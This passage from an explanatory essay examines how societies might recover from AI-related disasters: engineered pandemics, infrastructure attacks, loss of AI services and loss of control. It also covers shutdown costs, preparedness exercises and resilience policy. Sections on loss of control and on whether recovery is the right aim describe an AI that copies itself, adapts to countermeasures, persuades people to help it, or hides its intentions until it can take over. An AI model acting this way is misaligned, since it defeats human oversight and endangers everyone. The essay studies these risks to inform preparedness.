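| Engineered pandemic | People | Black Death, COVID-19 | Someone could release a disease again, and few people now grow their own food |
| Attack on infrastructure | Physical capital, networks of exchange | NotPetya, the Iberian blackout, wartime bombing | Attackers can return, and neighbours may be in trouble too |
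| Sudden loss of AI services | Networks of exchange, working knowledge | The CrowdStrike fault, the loss of writing in Greece | Staff may never have learned the older method |
| War made faster by AI | People, physical capital, institutions | The Second World War, wars since 1946 | A nuclear war could leave few undamaged countries |
| Loss of control | Institutions, and people's power to rebuild them | The conquest of the Americas | The opponent could copy itself and might have no use for survivors |

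An engineered pandemic would kill people and leave buildings and machines intact, as the Black Death did. But most medieval Europeans knew how to farm, whereas most people today depend on services that specialists run. COVID-19 struck a modern economy but killed too few people to show how many specialists a country can lose before its services stop. The 1918 influenza was deadlier, but far fewer households had electricity then. Modern medicine is the main advantage people have today over those in 1348, though an attacker could release a disease in several places, or release another after people had a vaccine for the first.

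An attack on infrastructure could stop machines or break them. If attackers only stopped them, the nearest cases would be NotPetya, after which engineers restored most services within weeks, and the Iberian blackout, after which they did so within hours. If attackers broke equipment that takes years to replace, the nearest case would be wartime bombing, after which Japanese cities took 15 to 20 years to regain their former size relative to other cities. Attacks also differ from accidents because attackers can target the parts that are hardest to replace.

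AI services could stop suddenly because of a technical fault, a bankruptcy, a war or a government order. Customers recovered quickly from the CrowdStrike fault, partly because the supplier knew the cause and was working on the repair. If a government banned a model after a serious accident, there would be no repair to wait for, and people would have to do the work without it. If everyone who knew the older method had retired, society would have lost the knowledge of how to do that work, as Greece lost writing when its palaces stopped employing scribes.

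Such a loss would hit some countries much harder than others. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, more than half of working-age people in the United Arab Emirates and Singapore use AI tools, compared with fewer than 10% in many poorer countries.

If AI systems identified targets and recommended responses faster than leaders could check them, a small clash could grow into a war before anyone had time to negotiate. This would change how a war starts more than how people recover from it, which would still depend on the weapons used and whether peace lasted. After the wars in the IMF's data, the rest of the world still traded with the countries that had fought, but in the nuclear war that Jehn and colleagues modelled, many countries lost at least half of their food imports.

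The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines loss of control as one or more general-purpose AI systems operating outside anyone's control, where regaining control is either extremely costly or impossible. Evidence about recovery bears only on the "extremely costly" cases, because people who can never regain control lack the means to recover. The section on loss of control also leaves out the slower process in which people come to rely on AI for so many decisions that they can no longer take back the power to make them.

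Experts disagree about how likely loss of control is. Some think it implausible, while others think it could end in human extinction. The report judged in February 2026 that AI systems showed early signs of the necessary abilities, but not at a level that would make loss of control possible.

The nearest precedents for an attack by an AI system are conquests and massacres. Recovery from these depended heavily on whether the attackers stayed in power, as they did in the Americas but not in Rwanda. Even in the Americas, the Spanish had a reason to keep people alive, because they wanted labour and tribute, but an AI system might have no such reason. If copies of it were running elsewhere, people also could not defeat it by driving it out of one capital.

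### A cause that does not go away

An earthquake is over within minutes, and people can start rebuilding the next day. Recovery is much harder when the cause remains. Plague returned to Egypt about 28 times while the country's irrigation system decayed. In the IMF's data, output did not recover in countries where fighting soon resumed.

Repeated damage can greatly delay a recovery, or prevent it, even when each new round is much smaller than the first. Suppose an attack disables 100 electricity substations and crews repair ten a week. If the attacker then stops, the crews finish in ten weeks. If the attacker disables four more each week, the number out of service falls by only six a week, and repairs take about 17 weeks. If the attacker disables ten a week, the crews never finish.

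A threat from AI can persist because AI is easy to copy. Some companies publish their models' weights, the numbers a model uses to turn a request into an answer, and nobody can recall them afterwards. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that websites can take down a dangerous model, which stops many casual users, but determined people can still find or keep copies. By contrast, a company that runs a model only on its own computers can fix a fault for every user at once. If criminals used a published model to attack a country, the police could arrest one group while others still had the same tool.

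Threats can also adapt. A month after PHP's emergency fixes, researchers found another flaw that gave attackers a similar way in. An AI system outside human control might adapt too. Gruetzemacher (2026) warns in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* that switching networks back on before dealing with such a system would bring back the original danger. Survivors might have to wait months to use the networks they needed to rebuild, whereas Spain's grid engineers could start restoring power at once.

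Not every AI disaster would adapt to recovery efforts. A faulty update or a supplier's bankruptcy does not, so repair crews can deal with it much as they deal with a storm.

### When no one outside can help

The best-documented recoveries, such as those of Maersk, Spain and Rwanda, drew heavily on places the shock had spared. A disaster that struck every country at once would leave few such places.

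Recovery can take much longer when many countries are damaged at once, because they need the same spare parts. Suppose the world's factories can make 100 large transformers a month. If one country loses 50, it can replace them in about two weeks, provided other customers let it go first. If 100 countries each lose 50, the factories need 50 months to make all 5,000, even if no factory has lost power. Some countries would then wait more than four years to repair the same amount of damage.

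Digital failures can reach many countries in hours because people everywhere use the same software. But a disaster that reaches every country can harm some less than others. A country that uses little AI would lose little if AI services stopped. In the crop model by Moersdorf and colleagues, Africa's harvests fell far less than Central Europe's. Sienicki and Sienicki similarly argue that even an unprecedented global disaster would not necessarily cause extinction, because people live in many places and in different circumstances.

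The least damaged countries might therefore be able to help, but many of them are poor and import fuel, medicine or fertiliser from the countries that would need their help. We can learn little about this situation from past recoveries, because help has usually come from richer places. Sienicki and Sienicki caution that evidence from local recoveries is a poor guide to a global one.

### Many services behind one supplier

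Ten services can be much more likely to fail together if they all rely on one supplier than if each has its own. Suppose a city has ten essential services, such as hospital records, payments and traffic control, and each is out of action 5% of the time. If the failures are independent, the chance that all ten are out at any given moment is 0.05 to the tenth power, or about 1 in 10 trillion. If the only cause of failure is a shared supplier that is down 5% of the time, all ten are out together for about 18 days a year.

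| Arrangement | All ten out at once | At least one out |
|---|---|---|
| Ten independent suppliers | About 1 in 10 trillion | 40% of the time |
| Two independent suppliers, five services each | 0.25% of the time | 9.75% of the time |
| One supplier | 5% of the time | 5% of the time |

In all three arrangements, each service fails equally often, and on average half a service is out at any moment. The city has trouble on 5% of days with a single supplier and 40% with ten, so a manager who counts those days will prefer the single supplier. But with ten suppliers, hospital staff who lose their records can usually still make payments, travel and call for help, whereas with one they lose everything at once.

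Real services are down much less than 5% of the time, which widens the gap between independent services and those that share a supplier. At a failure rate of 1%, ten independent services would all be down at once about one part in 100 billion billion of the time, and ten with a shared supplier 1% of the time. A shared supplier does have one advantage in recovery, because one repair may restore every service.

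Buyers can also share a supplier without knowing it. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, warns that companies using several AI suppliers may still depend on the same model or the same cloud company, which rents out computers. Suppose a hospital uses two AI suppliers, each of which fails 5% of the time. If their failures are independent, both are down 0.25% of the time. But if both rent computers from one cloud company, whose faults cause four fifths of each supplier's failures, both are down about 4% of the time, so the second supplier adds very little protection.

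Shared suppliers can also make a deliberate shutdown more damaging. Jackson points out that many firms' AI systems may run in the same data centre, so its operator could stop one misbehaving system only by cutting off all the others. He recommends building ways to find and isolate a single customer's system. The arithmetic can't establish how concentrated the world's essential services are, which has to be measured. The CrowdStrike fault shows only that one supplier can disrupt many industries on the same day.

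### Repairs that need the broken tools

A disaster may disable the tools that repair crews need. The CrowdStrike fault, for example, crashed the servers where some companies kept the keys to their encrypted disks. Advice from the American cybersecurity agency, CISA, covers a related danger, according to the law firm Crowell. A power or water company may plan to reinstall its control software after an attack, but the installation must first contact a licensing server that is also down.

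A lack of staff can slow recovery. After Hurricane Sandy struck New York in 2012, the airports reopened fairly quickly, but flights were still delayed because road and rail problems kept airline staff from getting to work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses this case to show how weakness in one service can hold back another.

AI could add new dependencies of this kind. If an AI assistant went down, engineers who use it to diagnose faults would have to find the cause themselves, possibly for the first time in years. The Polish colonoscopy study suggests that such people might do worse than they once did, though the evidence is weak. Switching the AI back on would not fully solve the problem. The Cloud Security Alliance distinguishes restoring a service from restoring trust in its decisions. A hospital whose AI had given dangerous advice would need to test it before relying on it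 again, which would take longer than restarting a pump.

### Repairs that AI could speed up

AI could also make recovery faster than any on record. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes systems that could help researchers develop medicines, find software flaws before attackers do, and forecast and manage emergencies. A vaccine developed in six months instead of eleven could save many lives in a severe pandemic. RAND's *AI and the Future of Emergency Management* (2026) counts 1,179 AI products for disaster preparation, response and recovery in the United States.

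The number of products is poor evidence that they work. In the RAND study, Jensen, Riposo and colleagues treat it as an open question whether language models can support emergency management effectively. The same abilities can also help attackers, who can exploit the software flaws that a tool finds.

Whether AI speeds recovery depends partly on the type of disaster. AI services would probably keep running during a natural pandemic, but many would go down after an attack on power and networks. After a loss of control over AI, people might be unwilling to trust any AI system, including those that were not involved.

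People can run AI models whose weights have been published on their own computers, so these models could keep working after a supplier failed, as long as users had electricity and a suitable machine. Published weights cannot be recalled, which makes a misused model harder to stop but also makes a sudden withdrawal of AI less complete.

### The cost of an emergency shutdown

Gruetzemacher considers the harm that stopping a dangerous AI system could cause, which most discussions of loss of control leave out. Governments might have to shut down networks, data centres or even power, and people would then have to recover from the shutdown as well as from what the AI had done. Losing digital networks for days could break supply chains, and losing power would endanger people who depend on medical equipment. He argues that leaders should order a shutdown only when the incident would do roughly as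 much damage as the shutdown itself.

Governments have a reason to prepare for shutdowns before they need one, because preparation lets leaders act earlier and on weaker evidence. Suppose leaders fear that an AI system will kill 20 million people, and that a shutdown would certainly stop it but would itself kill 2 million. The shutdown saves lives on average only if the threat has more than a 10% chance of being real. If stocks of food, fuel and medicine cut the deaths from the shutdown to 500,000, that threshold falls to 2.5%. Preparation would also lead leaders to order more shutdowns in response to false alarms, which is acceptable only if the preparations work as well as leaders believe.

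Gruetzemacher also argues that a recovery should be judged on more than its speed. A country could restore power and networks quickly by handing control of them to a few people, and later generations might never regain that control. Belfield similarly worried that a recovered world could be worse governed than ours.

The argument is sound within its limits, but no direct evidence supports it, because nobody has ever shut down a whole country's networks and power to stop an AI system. The nearest case is the Iberian blackout, which lasted 16 hours at most. Any estimate of the harm from a shutdown lasting weeks, or of how much of that harm preparation would prevent, is therefore a guess.

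### Plans and exercises

Governments have barely begun to plan for such events. In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (2025), Somani, Friedman and colleagues found no common framework for analysing loss of control and no clear threshold at which it should trigger an emergency response. China has gone further than most in some respects. It classes AI security incidents alongside natural disasters, and a national committee issued an emergency guide for generative AI services in September 2025, according to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025). Curi describes planning inside AI companies that deals more with the public and political reaction than with repair, and focuses mainly on educating members of Congress.

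To find out what governments would need in a disaster caused by AI, RAND ran the same two-hour exercise four times (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025, *Infinite Potential*). Players took the roles of senior American officials during a huge cyberattack. At first they did not know who was responsible. A week later in the game, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents had caused it and were spreading through networks around the world.

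Players in these exercises wanted very different responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or AI, so they needed to identify the attacker quickly. They also wanted secure communications, backup systems for essential services, and a detailed plan written before the crisis. They thought the United States had no such plan. The exercises show which gaps informed people notice when they imagine a crisis. They can't show whether the plans or backups would work, because the organisers wrote the scenario and nobody had to restore a real power grid.

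### Evidence for the proposed preparations

The most practical advice comes from CI Fortify, an initiative CISA launched in May 2026 (American Hospital Association, 2026). CISA asks operators of essential services to assume that telecommunications, the internet and outside suppliers may be unreliable, and that attackers may already have some access to their equipment (TechInformed). It also wants them to be able to operate "for weeks to months" while cut off from other networks (Cybersecurity Dive), and to practise switching to manual control.

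There is good evidence that **manual fallbacks** help in short failures like Maersk's, but no modern country has tested them in a failure lasting months. As Jackson acknowledges, they also cost money, because an operator must maintain the old equipment and train people to use it as well as the new. Small operators may be unable to afford this. In August 2026, Cybersecurity Dive reported that Iran-linked hackers had attacked water utilities in at least 12 American states, and that the utilities were overworked and short of money. The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, suggests that organisations like these hold a "Day Without Internet" drill. A drill can reveal a missing skill cheaply, but staff who know it will end by evening face little of the strain of a real failure.

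**Food stocks** have the longest record. The state granaries of Qing China contributed to the calm of the eighteenth century, though they were not the only reason for it. Gruetzemacher calls food the easiest place to start because researchers have already studied how to feed people after a catastrophe, and he complains that no state has acted on that work. Some countries, such as Finland and Switzerland, keep emergency reserves, but they did not build them for a worldwide loss of industry. If yields stayed as low as in the crop model, a six-month reserve would help only if people used those months to find other ways of producing food.

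**Medical stocks** are harder to choose. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists vaccines, antibiotics and equipment among the measures against AI-enabled biological attacks. Stored vaccines help only against diseases that someone foresaw, and antibiotics don't work against viruses. Masks and protective suits are useful against many infections, so they are a safer choice against an unknown one. They would also make nurses and power-station workers more willing to keep coming to work, which would matter more in a pandemic deadlier than COVID-19.

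Offline records have the clearest single piece of evidence, the one Maersk server that was off the network when the virus arrived. The server's data survived by luck, but a planned offline copy needs regular updates and test restorations. Records also preserve facts better than skills, so a printed manual helps an engineer who has run a plant by hand much more than one who never has.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds little concrete evidence on how well most resilience measures work against AI risks, though research on disasters, health and climate suggests that similar measures reduce damage and improve recovery. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* calls incident response and resilience necessary, particularly where prevention is difficult.

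Better measurement would help. The *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (2025) proposes a way to measure a society's resilience to AI and highlights the tension between preserving an existing system and changing it. A country that rebuilt its services exactly as they were, with the same single supplier, would recover quickly but be just as fragile as before.

### Whether recovery is the right aim

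One objection is that a takeover by AI would leave nobody to recover. Gruetzemacher attributes much of the neglect of his subject to the assumption that loss of control is unmanageable, and cites the 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that a system far more capable than people would hide its intentions until it could win, then leave no survivors. In that case, food stocks and offline records would be useless, and the only protection would be not to build such a system.

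If they are right about such systems, no evidence from past recoveries applies, because every past recovery had survivors who were free to act. Gruetzemacher replies that even a superintelligent system must obey physical and mathematical limits, so engineers could, for example, give power plants shutdown switches that work only by hand. He accepts that experts would need to identify and test such safeguards, and that even with good ones, an AI might persuade people to help it. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) takes a middle position, that people may be able to recover from a loss of control, but only if they already have systems that can absorb failures and rebuild.

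The disagreement is mainly about how capable the AI would be. Yudkowsky and Soares's argument does not weaken the case for preparing for an engineered pandemic, a failed supplier or a loss of control to a weaker system. It is a reason not to treat recovery as a substitute for prevention, since better recovery would not reduce permanent losses that happen without a recoverable disaster first.

Supporters of resilience answer that it is neglected and practical. Gruetzemacher notes that hardening power grids or storing food does not require governments to slow AI development or researchers to solve alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Yet little has been done, even though the work seems easy to agree on. One explanation, from the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, is that the benefits of resilience are spread over everyone, so each company or agency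 has too little reason to pay for them.

Jackson argues that resilience could also justify its cost by giving a country a lasting advantage over rivals. In his example, a country that gets advanced AI later but suffers 5% lower costs from AI accidents eventually overtakes the leader. Suppose AI brings each country benefits of 100 a year, the leader's accidents cost 95 a year, and the follower starts five years later with accident costs of 90.25. The leader gains 5 a year and the follower 9.75, so the follower catches up a little over five years after it starts. But if accidents cost the leader only 10 a year, the follower gains 90.5 a year against the leader's 90 and needs 900 years to catch up. The argument is strong only if the costs of AI nearly cancel its benefits, and Jackson places the costs so far at the mild end.

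Confidence in recovery could also encourage risk-taking, which economists call moral hazard. In the earlier example, a 10% chance of a global catastrophe and a 20% chance of permanent loss afterwards gave a 2% risk of both. Better preparation might cut the chance of permanent loss after a catastrophe to 10%. But if AI companies and governments then took risks that doubled the chance of a catastrophe to 20%, the combined risk would be 2% again.

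Preparation can also reduce risk-taking. A hospital or water company with no manual fallback has a strong reason to keep a suspect AI system running, because switching it off would stop the service. Nobody has measured, for AI, how much preparation reduces risk-taking or how much it encourages it. The temptation to take more risks should be weaker if those who take them still pay for the damage, for instance through liability laws or insurance, since food stocks would then protect the public but not the companies.
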